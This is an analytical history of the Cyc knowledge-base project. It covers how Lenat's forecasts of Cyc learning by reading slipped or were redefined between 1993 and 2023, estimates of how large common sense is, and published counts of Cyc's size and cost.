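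For growth to speed up in percentage terms, c has to rise with K. Lenat had reason to expect this, because the number of possible analogies grows much faster than the number of concepts. In his lecture, he pointed out that nine concepts make only 36 pairs, too few to expect anything useful. A million concepts make about 500 billion pairs. If a fixed share of pairs led to new knowledge, c would double whenever K doubled. From the same crossover at 10 million, growth would be slow at first and then take off, with the system's own learning taking 25 years for the first doubling, 12.5 for the second and a little over six for the third.

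But most pairs make worthless analogies. One of the team's examples was that juries and doughnuts both come in twelves. The system would have to search through the bad analogies to find the good ones, and that work could easily grow as fast as the supply of analogies. Mistakes also compound, because a wrong assertion taken from one text becomes part of the background for understanding the next.

The gain from understanding text better also has a limit. Once a system reads nearly every sentence correctly, more common sense can't make it much more accurate, and its speed depends on computers, the supply of texts and the people checking the results. If checking an assertion takes a fifth as long as writing one, the same staff could add five times as many assertions a year as before, but that rate would not rise as the knowledge base grew.

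## How the milestones were restated from 1993 to 2023

Lenat's deadline of the end of 1994 passed as the project was leaving MCC to become Cycorp. He kept the idea of a crossover, the point at which Cyc would learn mainly by reading, but changed its date, how much knowledge it required and who would supply that knowledge. In 2016 he declared Cyc essentially done, though by then he no longer meant that it learned mainly by reading.

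### A million axioms and ten more years

By November 1995 Cyc had about a million hand-written axioms, the number Lenat remembered planning for in the early 1980s. He wrote in Communications of the ACM that the plan had been for this "critical mass" to let Cyc collect further knowledge through language understanding and machine learning from the mid-1990s. But he described the project as only "moving toward the transition point", and said he had very high hopes for language understanding and machine learning in the next ten years.

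The article omits the 1989 target of 50 million entries, though entries and axioms may not be the same unit. If the crossover needed 50 million, the theory went untested, because Cyc never got near that number. But Cyc had reached a million and the transition still hadn't come, which counts against the theory if a million was supposed to be enough. A defender could reply that the million axioms had to cover "an appreciable fraction" of the required knowledge, and perhaps they didn't.

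Lenat argued that the exact number of assertions was misleading. Cyc included about a thousand occupations. The staff could enter one assertion that occupations are mostly unrelated, plus a thousand like "surgeons are doctors", instead of another million like "surgeons are rarely masons". This is a good reason not to judge Cyc by size alone, but Lenat himself had chosen size as a milestone, and he offered no other measure of how close the transition was.

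He also wrote that a decade later Cyc could help check documents, for instance by highlighting an author's unkept promise to return to a subject. *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (Stanford Magazine, 2002) listed nearly the same application among Cyc's possible uses: a word processor that flags when a writer promises three topics but delivers two. Both statements count as hopes because they describe only what Cyc could do.

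In Scientific American in 1995, Lenat wrote that "the goal of a general artificial intelligence is in sight", but gave no date. Press reports in 1997 and 1998, including one by Otis Port in BusinessWeek, gave 2020 or 2025 for what Lenat called a "generally intelligent artifact". That is a much larger goal than reading, so these dates don't mean he had moved his forecast for reading to the 2020s.

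### Volunteers instead of staff

By 2001 Lenat was counting on the public to speed up Cyc's learning. Clive Thompson, who profiled him that year in the magazine Lingua Franca, described a graph Lenat drew of that learning. The curve rose gradually from 1985 to 2000, while staff entered knowledge by hand, and steeply from 2001, as thousands or millions of volunteers joined in. It flattened around ten years later, because by then Cyc would have read everything and talked to everyone willing to teach it. Thompson and Gary Anthes, who wrote about Cyc in 2002, reported a schedule of 10 million assertions in 2002, 100 million by 2007 and everything humanity knows by about 2011.

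Kurzweil Library's *Firm aims to ‘computerize’ common sense* (2002), a summary of a CNN story from that April, gives the same middle date, with Cyc reaching 100 million things, about as many as a typical person knows, in five years. "It's difficult to predict the course thereafter," Lenat added. These numbers count only as background under the scoring rules because the journalists paraphrased them. But the 2007 date is probably Lenat's, since "thereafter" makes little sense unless he had just given the five-year figure himself. The 2011 date is less certain because by April 2002 he was declining to predict anything beyond 2007.

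The first step was OpenCyc, a free version with about 60,000 assertions, whose users could teach Cyc new things. In June, Hiltzik (2001) reported in the Los Angeles Times that the public would see Cyc that summer. Stanford Magazine's March/April 2002 issue still described the release as coming later that year. An Associated Press story carried by IOL then quoted Lenat as saying "We stand on the threshold of success" and reported that Cycorp had opened a download link in the spring, though for the time being only people with Linux computers could teach Cyc.

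According to Stanford Magazine, Cyc had about 1.5 million assertions after 18 years, or roughly 83,000 a year. To reach the forecast 10 million in 2002, it would have had to gain 8.5 million in a year, about a hundred times the average. Paid staff couldn't do that, so the forecast depended almost entirely on outside contributors with Linux machines. Lenat's team had programmed Cyc to check new entries against its existing assertions. This catches contradictions, but not false statements on subjects those assertions don't cover.

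Even if the volunteers had kept to the new schedule, the old one would still have been wrong. In 1989 Lenat expected Cyc to grow mostly by its own learning once it had about 50 million entries. In 2002 he apparently expected people, mostly volunteers rather than employees, to carry it a long way towards 100 million. They didn't come close. An article by David Auerbach, excerpted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, put Cyc at 5 million assertions after more than 25 years and reported that Lenat had said it would need 100 million to reason like a human.

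Thompson's profile also gives a different account of the original plan. As excerpted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*, it has Lenat estimating in 1983 that the project would take twenty years and have a 10 to 20 percent chance of success. On that account, Cyc still had two years left in 2001. But in his lecture of about 1987, Lenat allowed only a decade before returning to learning. The two estimates are consistent if the twenty years included a second decade of reading. In that case, however, Cyc should have been reading for several years by the time Thompson met Lenat.

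### From learning to being ready for use

In MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005), Lenat hoped Cyc would "eventually" read without help, but the article gives no date for this. Its phrase "another two decades" is the reporter's and refers to a greatly expanded Cyc underlying countless software applications, not to reading. In the abstract of his talk *Computers versus Common Sense*, from about the end of 2006, Lenat promised a realistic timetable for artificial intelligence, but the abstract itself has no dates.

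By 2014 Lenat was talking mainly about usefulness. He told Business Insider (2014) that "for the first time" Cycorp was close to having something applicable enough to discuss. According to later accounts of a 2015 talk, he said that the knowledge pump was 95 percent primed. It's not clear what the 95 percent refers to. It could mean that Cyc had 95 percent of the knowledge it needed for reading to take over, in which case the crossover was close. If it meant 95 percent of all common sense, Cyc should already have been reading fairly well. Even if each passage required ten independent facts, as in the earlier calculation, Cyc would have had all ten for 60 percent of passages.

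Lenat went further in March 2016, as a new company, Lucid, was starting to sell Cyc. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he gave "the doneness of Cyc" as part of the reason for selling it. He said that work remained, but that most of the missing knowledge belonged to particular fields, such as finance or oncology. In WIRED's *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), he also said Cyc was ready for the real world.

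This changed what "done" meant. In the original plan, hand entry would wind down because Cyc could take over. Cyc should then have been able to get specialist knowledge from texts, because textbooks cover subjects like oncology, whereas hardly anyone writes down that half a table is not a table. Yet Michael Stewart, Lucid's chief executive, told MIT Technology Review that the company interviewed experts and went through clients' documents to add what each project needed. Builders of expert systems had worked in much the same way. Cyc's common sense may well have shortened the interviews, which would be a real achievement, but Lenat had forecast that Cyc would take over from hand entry.

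In *Why “AI” is Only Half the Answer*, a set of slides for petroleum engineers, Lenat (2018) called Cyc "more or less done" and said that a new application needed only a slight extension of it. He now saw combining statistics with logic as the path to "real AI". Cyc's hand-entered knowledge was originally meant to make machine learning possible. In the slides, he treated machine learning as a separate source of power and used logic for what it did badly, such as explaining an answer or working from little data.

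One slide is about students solving 11x = 44. Some subtract 11 instead of dividing by it. A student who also borrows in every subtraction, even when it isn't needed, turns 44 − 11 into 213. Lenat reported that Cyc predicts this answer and that some students do give it. Cyc derives the answer from a few rules about common mistakes, without a large collection of wrong answers. This is a good example of reasoning, but it isn't evidence about how Cyc acquires knowledge.

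Lenat's last paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, came out on July 31, 2023, a month before he died. His co-author, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, described it as a review of what Cyc had tried to do, an outline of what to expect of real artificial intelligence, and a call to reconcile the symbolic tradition with large language models. The subtitle, *What LLMs might learn from Cyc*, reverses the old forecast, since other programs had learned from text and Lenat was now proposing what Cyc could offer them.

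### Moved deadlines and redefined goals

| Date | Milestone | Deadline | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Language understanding and machine learning supply new knowledge | Next ten years, as a hope | Later date; required size down to a million axioms |
| 1997–98 | A "generally intelligent artifact" | 2020 or 2025, in press reports | A larger goal |
| 2001–02 | 10 million assertions, then 100 million | 2002, then 2007 | Later date; volunteers replace staff |
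| 2001 | Cyc learns everything humanity knows | About 2011, in press reports | New date for the end of the reading stage of 1987 |
| 2005 | Cyc underlies countless applications | About 2025, in a reporter's words | Success means wide use |
| 2015 | Knowledge pump 95 percent primed | None | A percentage replaces the date |
| 2016 | General knowledge essentially complete | Declared met | Success means ready to sell |
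| 2018 | Statistics and logic together lead to "real AI" | None | Machine learning becomes a partner |
| 2023 | Language models combined with the symbolic approach | None | Success includes helping other systems |

Until 2002, Lenat mostly moved deadlines, and his forecast for 2007 could still be checked by counting the assertions that year. After 2002, he mostly redefined the goal, and only the prediction of wide use still had a date. A milestone without a deadline can't be scored as missed, so the later statements look better on a scorecard than the earlier ones without being more accurate.

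### Calculating the slippage

When a forecaster gives two dates for the same milestone, dividing the shift in the target by the time between the statements gives a slippage ratio:

slippage = (new target − old target) ÷ (date of new statement − date of old statement)

In 1990 Lenat and Guha expected the move to reading in about 1995, five years away. If Lenat's 1995 remark means about 2005, the move was then ten years away, and the ratio of years slipped to years passed was 2 (ten years to five).

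When the ratio is exactly 1, the target date slips a year for every year of work, so the target stays equally far away. Lenat's size targets are a rough example. In 1989 he expected 50 million entries in a little over five years, and in 2002 he expected 100 million things in five. When the ratio is below 1, the target gets closer. With R years left and a steady ratio s, the wait is R ÷ (1 − s) years, so a milestone five years away with a ratio of 0.5 will arrive in ten years. As s approaches 1, the wait grows without limit.

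The ratio of 2 depends heavily on how one reads a single sentence. Lenat wrote that his hopes for the next ten years were high, but the ratio assumes he expected the transition in the tenth year. If he had the middle of the decade in mind, the ratio is 1. If "moving toward the transition point" meant that the transition was two years off, the ratio is 0.4. A strict reader could say that he gave a hope and no date, so no ratio can be calculated.

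| Milestone | Earlier statement | Later statement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to reading | 1990: about 1995 | 1995: about 2005 | 2.0 |
| Move to reading, latest date allowed for "mid-1990s" | 1990: 1996 | 1995: about 2005 | 1.8 |
| Move to reading, middle of the "next 10 years" | 1990: about 1995 | 1995: about 2000 | 1.0 |
| Move to reading, if it was to follow 100 million assertions | 1990: about 1995 | 2001: about 2007 | 1.1 |
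| Cyc learns everything people know | 1987: about 2007 | 2001: about 2011 | 0.3 |
| Cyc runs on nearly every computer | 1990: about 2000 | 2005: about 2025 | 1.7 |

The low figure for learning everything people know compares the two decades that Lenat and Feigenbaum allowed for their first two stages, counted from publication, with the end of Lenat's curve in 2001. Cyc had not come close to learning everything people know by 2011, although the figure makes the project look nearly on schedule. The ratio measures how much a forecaster's dates change, so an overconfident forecaster can keep it low by refusing to change them.

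The last row uses Lenat and Guha's earlier expectation that, by around 2000, nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc. The 2025 date doesn't belong in the series for reading because it concerns commercial use. Including it there would move the target from 2005 to 2025 in the ten years after 1995, again giving a ratio of 2. The statements from 2005 onward include no new date for reading, so its slippage can't be calculated after 2002.

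### Was it reasonable to restate them?

Revising a forecast is often right, especially when its date has become impossible, and Lenat had good reasons to revise his plans. MCC had asked the project for little more than a report once or twice a year. After the spin-off, Cycorp had to find customers, and it didn't get its first substantial government contract until 1996. In 2005 Lenat told MIT Technology Review that "maybe 50 percent" of the company's funding pushed it in the direction it needed to go.

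Half-time work can explain some slippage, but not a ratio that stays at 1 or more. If five years of full-time work remain and half the company's effort goes into it, the work will take ten years. A forecaster who notices this immediately moves the date five years later and doesn't move it again. One who keeps estimating as if everybody worked on it full time moves the date half a year later every year, which is a ratio of 0.5.

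Funding is a weaker excuse for the slip between 1990 and 1995, because MCC supported the project for nearly all of that time. Perhaps Lenat chose ten years in 1995 because he expected less funding. But if that meant five years of work at half speed, the project was still as many years of work away from reading as it had been in 1990.

Changes in technology are a better defense. In 1984 Lenat couldn't have planned on millions of people being online, and it made sense to try using them once they were. By 2016 neural networks were learning from data on a scale that few people had foreseen, and insisting that Cyc do all its own learning would have been stubborn. Lenat had also raised the idea of combining methods by 1995, when he guessed that most applications would end up drawing on several sources, including Cyc and neural networks.

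The omissions in the restatements are harder to defend. In 1995 Lenat described the changes to Cyc's language in detail, but he didn't explain why a million axioms had failed to bring the transition he remembered planning for. The new goals also needed new tests. His 2018 claim that a new application takes only a slight extension of Cyc would have made a good test if he had said how many hours the extension takes.

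## How much knowledge common sense was thought to require

To predict when reading would take over from hand-encoding, Cyc's builders needed some idea of how much an ordinary adult knows. Nobody can count this directly, so estimators count something else, such as the articles in an encyclopedia or the hours in a childhood, and multiply by a guess at how many pieces of knowledge go with each one. Most of the differences between the estimates come from these guesses, which are harder to check than the fairly easily verified counts.

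### A million concepts

In a 1987 paper, Lenat and Feigenbaum reported that three recent, independent estimates had all come to about a million concepts, counted in frames. Later accounts of the longer 1991 version include a fourth estimate, based on the number of brain cells. The table shows each calculation as given, next to a version with different but plausible assumptions.

| Method | Sum as given | Result | Recalculated |
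|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 30,000 articles × 30 frames | 900,000 | 385,000 |
| Dictionary | 200,000 words × "a few" languages | 1 million, if "a few" is five | 280,000 |
| Childhood | 4 memories an hour × 200,000 hours | 800,000 | 491,000 |
| Brain cells | Square root of a trillion | 1 million | 293,000 |

The encyclopedia estimate was attributed to Cyc in 1987 and later to the computer scientist Alan Kay. The 30 frames per article are close to the 25 that the 1985 plan allowed for each of the first 400 articles. But the team had picked those articles for their variety, so later ones should have needed fewer new frames.

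About half of those 25 frames were to be common-sense concepts, of which the plan implied roughly 10,000 in all. The other 12.5 frames per article were for its own subject, which makes 375,000 frames over 30,000 articles. On these figures, the million is mostly an estimate of what a desk encyclopedia contains, and common sense is about 1 percent of it. The estimate also depends on the encyclopedia chosen. The *Britannica*, with nine times as many articles, would need 8.1 million frames at 30 each, but reading it doesn't take nine times as much common sense.

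The dictionary estimate came from Japan's Electronic Dictionary Research project (EDR), which was building dictionaries for computers to use. It counted one frame for each word in each language. But "dog" and the Japanese "inu" name the same concept, so a second language should add few new concepts. If nine-tenths of the words in each further language name concepts already counted, five languages need 280,000 concepts instead of a million. The estimate could also be too low, because words like "pen" have several meanings and many familiar things have no word of their own.

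Marvin Minsky supplied the estimate from childhood, which assumes that people add four entries an hour to long-term memory until they grow up. Lenat and Feigenbaum put the time from birth to age 21 at 200,000 hours. Some retellings call these waking hours, but there aren't nearly that many:

- All hours: 21 × 365.25 × 24 ≈ 184,000, which gives 736,000 entries
- Waking hours, at 16 a day: 21 × 365.25 × 16 ≈ 123,000, which gives 491,000 entries

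Lenat and Feigenbaum evidently rounded up the total number of hours. They suggested that people might spend some of their sleep organizing memories, so including sleep wasn't necessarily a mistake.

The rate of four an hour is much less certain than the number of hours. According to Davies's summary of Lenat and Guha's 1990 book, Minsky estimated that about 10 million entries are added to long-term memory between birth and age eight. Eight years contain about 70,000 hours, so a child would have to add 143 entries an hour, or 214 per waking hour. At four an hour, the child would add only 280,000. The two figures credited to Minsky differ by a factor of about 36, far more than the difference made by counting only waking hours.

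The brain-cell estimate assumes that each of a trillion brain cells handles a simple inference from one concept to another. A million concepts make a trillion ordered pairs, so there are enough cells for a million concepts. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum mentioned the trillion inferences only in passing and called the idea an oversimplification. They also said that counting neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons) gave much larger numbers, but that the meaning of those numbers was unclear because nobody knew how the brain stores memories. So the brain was at first an awkward case for their estimate of a million concepts, and was only later used to support it.

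Taking a square root also reduces the effect of errors in the cell count. Modern counts put the number of neurons at about 86 billion rather than a trillion, but this lowers the estimate only from one million concepts to 293,000. The estimate depends far more on the assumption that every concept is linked to every other. If each concept were linked to just 100 others, a trillion cells would be enough for 10 billion concepts.

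The recalculated figures agree with one another to within a factor of two, about as closely as the originals did. This agreement is not good evidence that the answer is 400,000, because each new figure depends on a new guess.

### How much of the million Cyc needed

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought 20 to 50 percent of the million frames would be enough, or 200,000 to 500,000. They based this on conversation, in which a speaker chooses a familiar concept to get an idea across and expects the listener to know it. A listener who often doesn't know several such concepts in a row is missing too much.

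Lenat and Feigenbaum assumed that speakers draw evenly on everything people know, so a listener who knows 30 percent of all concepts would recognize 30 percent of those that come up. Such a listener would miss three in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). A listener who knows half the concepts would miss three in a row one time in eight. That might be tolerable for a pupil with a patient teacher, but a reader who doesn't know half the concepts in an ordinary newspaper will struggle to understand it. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had no data on how evenly the useful concepts were spread.

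### Estimates in facts and assertions

A concept is only a name until somebody writes axioms about it, so a million concepts need more than a million axioms. In 1995 Lenat reported roughly ten hand-written axioms for each concept in Cyc. At that ratio, a million concepts would need 10 million axioms. Lenat and colleagues' 1990 target of 100 million axioms would require 100 per concept.

The estimates in these smaller units vary much more than the ones in concepts.

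| Date | Amount | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | A billion things | What a six-year-old knows |
| 1989 | Tens of millions of facts, rules, stories and so on | What everybody knows |
| 1990 | About 100 million axioms | Human consensus knowledge |
| 1991 | About 10 million facts | The point where reading overtakes hand entry |
| 1995 | A million axioms | An "appreciable fraction" of what reading requires |
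| 2001–02 | 100 million things, in press reports | What a typical person knows |

Paul Wallich gave the figure of 10 million facts in a 1991 Scientific American report on Cyc, describing it as a break-even level. The figure fits the 1990 target well, since 10 million is a tenth of 100 million. It also fits the tenfold growth that Lenat and Guha expected from a knowledge base of about a million assertions.

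According to later accounts, Cyc's builders said around 1990 that their million assertions were 0.1 percent of common sense and that they needed 10 to 50 percent. This would make the total a billion and the reading threshold at least 100 million, ten times Wallich's figure. The 0.1 percent figure doesn't fit the rest of the plan, because tenfold growth would have brought Cyc to only 1 percent of common sense. If the total was instead 100 million, the million assertions were 1 percent, and tenfold growth would have brought Cyc to the 10 percent threshold.

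The billion may still have come from Lenat. In his 1989 editorial, he compared about 10,000 things stored in EURISKO with about a billion known by a six-year-old. A child would have to learn about five things every second from birth to reach that total. In the same editorial, he put what "everybody knows" at tens of millions of items. Perhaps the billion included private memories that Cyc didn't need, such as what every room at home looks like. If so, 0.1 percent could be correct as a share of everything a child remembers but misleading as a measure of Cyc's progress toward common sense.

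### Measuring memory in bits

In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer instead estimated how much people retain. Ralph Merkle's article *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* describes the method. Landauer used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and later took tests sensitive enough to detect even vague memories. Comparing their scores with those of people who hadn't seen or heard the material separated what they remembered from what they could guess. Dividing the amount remembered by the study time gave about two bits per second for every kind of material, or roughly a billion bits over a lifetime.

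Estimates based on the brain's hardware are far higher. Merkle cites counts of 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, each of which might hold a few bits. Even at one bit each, that is 10,000 to a million times Landauer's figure. But the brain is highly redundant, and nobody knows how many synapses contribute to memory. In *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*, a reply to a critique, Landauer (1988) distinguished how much people remember from their underlying cognitive capacities.

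Comparing a billion bits with Cyc requires an estimate of how many bits an assertion takes. If a simple assertion consists of three terms, each chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, each term takes about 17 bits and the assertion about 50. A billion bits would then hold 20 million assertions, which is within the range Cyc's builders were discussing. It is also far too many for common sense alone, because most of what people remember is faces, tunes and events in their own lives.

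The hourly rate matches even better. Two bits per second is 7,200 bits an hour, or 144 assertions of 50 bits each. Minsky's 10 million entries by age eight came to 143 an hour. But this match comes from the choice of three terms per assertion. With ten terms, which is reasonable for a rule with several conditions, the rate falls to 43 an hour and the lifetime total to 6 million.

The same arithmetic could reconcile Minsky's two figures if an entry was a whole frame in 1987 and a single assertion in 1990. At four entries an hour, Landauer's rate allows 1,800 bits per entry, enough for 36 simple assertions. This reading is a guess, because "entry" was not defined.

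### How independent were the estimates?

Lenat and Feigenbaum called the three estimates from 1987 independent. But their acknowledgements say that many of the paper's ideas emerged in a series of meetings, and list both Minsky and Kay as participants. The encyclopedia estimate also used Cyc's own encyclopedia. Only the dictionary project was clearly independent of both the meetings and Cyc, and its 200,000 words come to a million only if the right number of languages is assumed.

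This could matter even if the participants didn't copy from one another. Anyone who has just heard a respected colleague say "a million" will be more comfortable guessing 30 frames per article than 3 or 300. Any of the guesses could easily have been several times higher or lower, so a small adjustment, conscious or not, would have been enough to make the answers match.

Lenat and Feigenbaum also treated estimates differently depending on their size. They presented the three estimates of about a million as agreeing, and gave reasons not to rely on the larger ones from synapses or from the detail in mental images. Their reasons were good, but nobody knew how memories are divided into "entries" either. The three methods also counted different things (encyclopedia topics, words and memories), so there was no particular reason for them to agree even if each was accurate.

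Later accounts kept the figure of a million but changed the unit. The 1987 estimate was a million frames, but in 1995 Lenat remembered planning for a million axioms. Looking back on the project in *Common Sense Reasoning* (2006), Panton, Matuszek and colleagues recalled that the team had expected to encode at least a million facts. At the 1995 ratio of ten axioms per concept, a million concepts would need ten million axioms, ten times the number Lenat remembered.

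Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the way to find out how much knowledge was needed was to build the knowledge base and see how large it became. They didn't claim that their estimates settled the question. Their approach was sensible, but no one can tell from the size of an unfinished knowledge base how much is missing. A better test would be to take newspaper articles that the staff had never seen, list the unstated facts a reader needs, and check how many were already in Cyc. If a million assertions covered 10 percent of them, the total needed would be around 10 million, or more if the staff had entered the most common facts first.

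### When one rule does the work of a million

All these estimates assume that pieces of common sense can be counted. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected readers to object that people know an effectively infinite number of things, and in a sense they do. Panton and colleagues give the example of asking Cyc whether the Earth can run a marathon. Cyc can prove that it can't, because the Earth is inanimate and inanimate objects can't run marathons. The same rule covers the Moon, a teapot and every other inanimate object in the knowledge base. Most people have never thought about whether a teapot can run a marathon, but they know the answer immediately. It isn't clear whether to count this as one piece of knowledge or thousands.

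In Lenat's example of a thousand occupations, one general assertion saved the staff from writing about a million others. The saving grows with the number of occupations: 2,000 would need about 2,000 assertions with the general one, and about 4 million without it. An estimate of the size of common sense can therefore be off by a factor of a thousand or more even if everyone agrees about what people know.

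A count of the concepts entered into Cyc also understates how many it can represent, because CycL has functions that build new concepts from existing ones. For example, staff can refer to liquid nitrogen by applying a "liquid form of" function to nitrogen. If Cyc has a thousand substances, this function provides names for a thousand liquids that nobody had to enter. Cycorp also connected Cyc to outside databases, which let it use facts such as stock prices without storing them as assertions.

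People probably store many conclusions that they could work out again. Cyc did too, and by 1995 it had inferred and saved millions of axioms beyond the million that staff had written. Minsky's and Landauer's methods count everything a person has stored, including any such conclusions, whereas the cost of building Cyc depends on how many assertions staff have to write. Even a perfect measurement of human memory would therefore give only a loose upper limit on how much must be entered by hand.

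## How fast the knowledge base grew and what it cost

Nobody knows how large a store of common sense has to be, and the size of Cyc itself is hard to establish. A program can count assertions in moments, but the project published a round number every few years and kept changing what it counted. It never released the full knowledge base for anyone else to check.

### The published counts

In 1990 Lenat and his colleagues reported over a million assertions and about 30,000 units, an early name for frames. In 1995 Lenat reported about 100,000 concepts and about a million axioms that staff had written by hand. He separately counted the "millions more" that Cyc had inferred and stored. Few later counts distinguish hand-written axioms from inferred ones as clearly.

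In 2002, Stanford Magazine reported that Cyc had 1.5 million assertions. David Auerbach gave a figure of 5 million after more than 25 years of work, which dates it to about 2010 or later. In March 2016, WIRED's *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* reported 15 million rules.

The next few figures are hard to reconcile. In his 2017 column *Sometimes the Veneer of Intelligence is Not Enough*, Lenat still gave 15 million rules and assertions, and added that relatively few were specific facts. Lecture slides by the computer scientist Heiko Paulheim for the University of Mannheim's *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025) give 21 million axioms and rules as of June 2017. By February 2018 Lenat was giving 24.5 million, with 1.5 million concepts. Cycorp's *Technology Overview* (2021) gives "more than 25 million" and the same number of concepts. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025),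 the fullest history of the project, gives the last figure, about 30 million by 2022.

| Date | Count | What was counted | Average added per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Over 1 million | Assertions | 170,000 (since 1984) |
| 1995 | About 1 million | Hand-written axioms | About none |
| 2002 | 1.5 million | Assertions | 80,000 |
| March 2016 | 15 million | Rules | 960,000 |
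| February 2018 | 24.5 million | Axioms and rules | 5 million |
| 2021 | Over 25 million | General rules and assertions | At least 160,000 |
| 2022 | About 30 million | Assertions | Up to 5 million |

A team of steady size is unlikely to have worked this unevenly. To add 5 million assertions a year, 50 people would each have to write 100,000, or 50 an hour. More likely, the 15 million figure was already out of date when WIRED printed it, or the later counts include kinds of entry that earlier counts left out. Either would make growth after 2016 look faster than it was.

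Outsiders could count only the parts that Cycorp released. *How to build a knowledge graph* (Kärle and Simsek, 2019) reproduces Paulheim's count of about 2.4 million facts and 118,499 individual things in OpenCyc, the free version. OpenCyc had started in 2001 with about 60,000 assertions. It also had 18,526 kinds of relation, compared with 1,673 in Wikidata, a volunteer-edited public database with 27 times as many facts. Cyc therefore had a very rich vocabulary for its size, which a count of assertions doesn't show.

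Liu found that the knowledge base doubled about every six years over the whole period. If it kept doubling at that pace, it would reach 100 million assertions in about 2032, but the recent counts give little reason to expect exponential growth to continue. Cyc gained about 1.4 million assertions a year between 2018 and 2022, and at that rate it would reach 100 million in the early 2070s.

### Scoring the size forecasts

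In 1990 Lenat and Guha expected the knowledge base to grow nearly tenfold in five years, doubling about every 18 months. The published count didn't grow. Several points in the forecasters' defense might explain some of the gap.

The project rewrote the knowledge base around 1990, when it moved from frames to predicate logic. Even if the staff had to throw away all of the old million assertions and write a million new ones, they would have written only two million by 1995, a fifth of what the forecast required.

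The two counts may also not be comparable. The 1990 figures average about 33 assertions per unit and the 1995 figures ten per concept, so the earlier count may have included routine entries that Lenat later left out. If Cyc had only ten comparable assertions for each of its 30,000 units in 1990, it had 300,000 in total, and the knowledge base roughly tripled by 1995. The number of concepts also more than tripled.

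The plan called for two person-centuries (200 person-years) of work in a decade, but by 1995 the project had spent about one. At the rate it achieved, 10,000 axioms per person-year, another person-century would have brought the total to two million. The extra people might have added fewer axioms than that rate implies. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Marcus reported that Cycorp's experiments with larger teams generally lowered total output, because the work became less coherent and the reporting chains longer.

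The forecast was about how much new knowledge people would put in before reading took over, so the millions of inferred axioms don't count toward it. Cyc derived them from knowledge it already had, and the project could have produced more just by running the inference engine for longer. Lenat didn't say how many there were, but including them might conceivably have brought the total close to ten million.

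The 1990 forecast scores as "late" under the scoring rules because Cyc did eventually pass ten million assertions. It did so sometime between Auerbach's report of 5 million and WIRED's report of 15 million, roughly 15 to 20 years after the deadline.

In 1989, Lenat forecast 5 million entries by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. The project published no later count in entries, so the first target is impossible to judge. The second can still be checked as a ratio, without converting units, because it implied hundredfold growth from the half million entries of 1989. Assertions didn't increase between 1990 and 1995, so nearly all of that growth would have had to come in about a year, before the 1990 count. That isn't credible, so the second forecast was a miss. If an entry was about the same as an assertion, even the 30 million of 2022 would fall well short of 50 million.

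The count of concepts looks better for the project. By 2018 Cyc had 1.5 million, more than the million frames that Lenat and Feigenbaum had estimated for everything people know. But that took 34 years, and the comparison depends on how many of the concepts were common sense rather than names of particular things.

### What the money and the person-years include

Copeland's *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997) gives the project's initial budget in 1984 as $50 million. On its website, Cycorp puts spending in the first decade at $100 million and the total since then at "hundreds of millions". Lenat's slides from 2018 give a much lower total of $120 million and 1,000 person-years over 33 years.

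The website's figure and Lenat's can't both be right unless they measure different things. If the first decade cost $100 million, only $20 million was left for the next 23 years, when Cycorp was paying a substantial technical staff. Spending $100 million on a person-century also works out at $1 million per person-year. That would have included computers and overheads, but it is four times what Lenat and Feigenbaum allowed for in 1987 ($50 million for 200 person-years). The web page also gives inconsistent dates for Lenat's founding of Cycorp, first the mid-1980s and, two sentences later, the mid-1990s.

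The 2018 slides are more useful because Lenat split the effort in two. He listed 1,000 person-years costing $120 million and 1,000 "collaborator-years", which he valued at $100 million on one slide and $80 million on the next. The total is 2,000 years of work and either $220 million or $200 million. Liu's totals of 2,000 person-years and $200 million match Lenat's lower figure.

Half of the 2,000 person-years was originally other people's work, which later descriptions omitted. In 2021 Cycorp said the knowledge base had taken over 2,000 years of work by scientists with doctorates and cost a quarter of a billion dollars. Two years later, Lenat and Marcus wrote that it had taken a coherent team of logicians and programmers 2,000 person-years. They also called Cyc a 50-person project lasting four decades, so the total may just be 50 multiplied by 40.

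The dollar figures are also rough. Lenat's $100 million for 1,000 collaborator-years works out to exactly $100,000 per year, which looks like a standard rate applied to an estimate of time. Liu found that labor cost about $100,000 per person-year throughout the project's history. US consumer prices nearly tripled between 1984 and 2022, so a constant rate is unlikely to reflect what people were paid, but it would be expected if someone had multiplied the years by a round number.

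The cost per assertion varies with the choice of totals:

| Totals used | Cost per assertion |
|---|---|
| 2018, staff only: $120 million, 24.5 million assertions | $4.90 |
| 2017, staff only: $120 million, 21 million assertions | $5.71 |
| 2022, with collaborators: $200 million, 30 million assertions | $6.67 |
| 2018, with collaborators: $220 million, 24.5 million assertions | $8.98 |
| 2021, Cycorp's total: $250 million, 25 million assertions | $10.00 |

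Paulheim estimated in 2018 what it costs to add one statement to a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which named relations link one thing to another. Kärle and Simsek quote his range as $0.10 to $6 per fact. Cyc's cost of $5.71 per assertion, based on the 2017 totals, is near the top of that range. The more of Cyc's assertions are general rules, the less fair the comparison is, because one general rule can stand in for many facts.

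### Eighty minutes or eight

Liu's totals work out to 15,000 assertions per person-year, or one every eight minutes in a working year of 2,000 hours. But Liu also reports the project's own estimate that encoding a rule took about 80 minutes, including the time to draw out the knowledge and to test and debug the rule. At that rate, a person-year yields only 1,500 rules, and 30 million rules would take 20,000 person-years.

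An early estimate on Paulheim's slides was that 350 person-years and 250,000 rules would be enough to capture the essence of the world's knowledge. That works out to 714 rules per person-year, or nearly three hours per rule. These estimates of the time needed per rule are therefore an hour or more, while the totals imply a few minutes.

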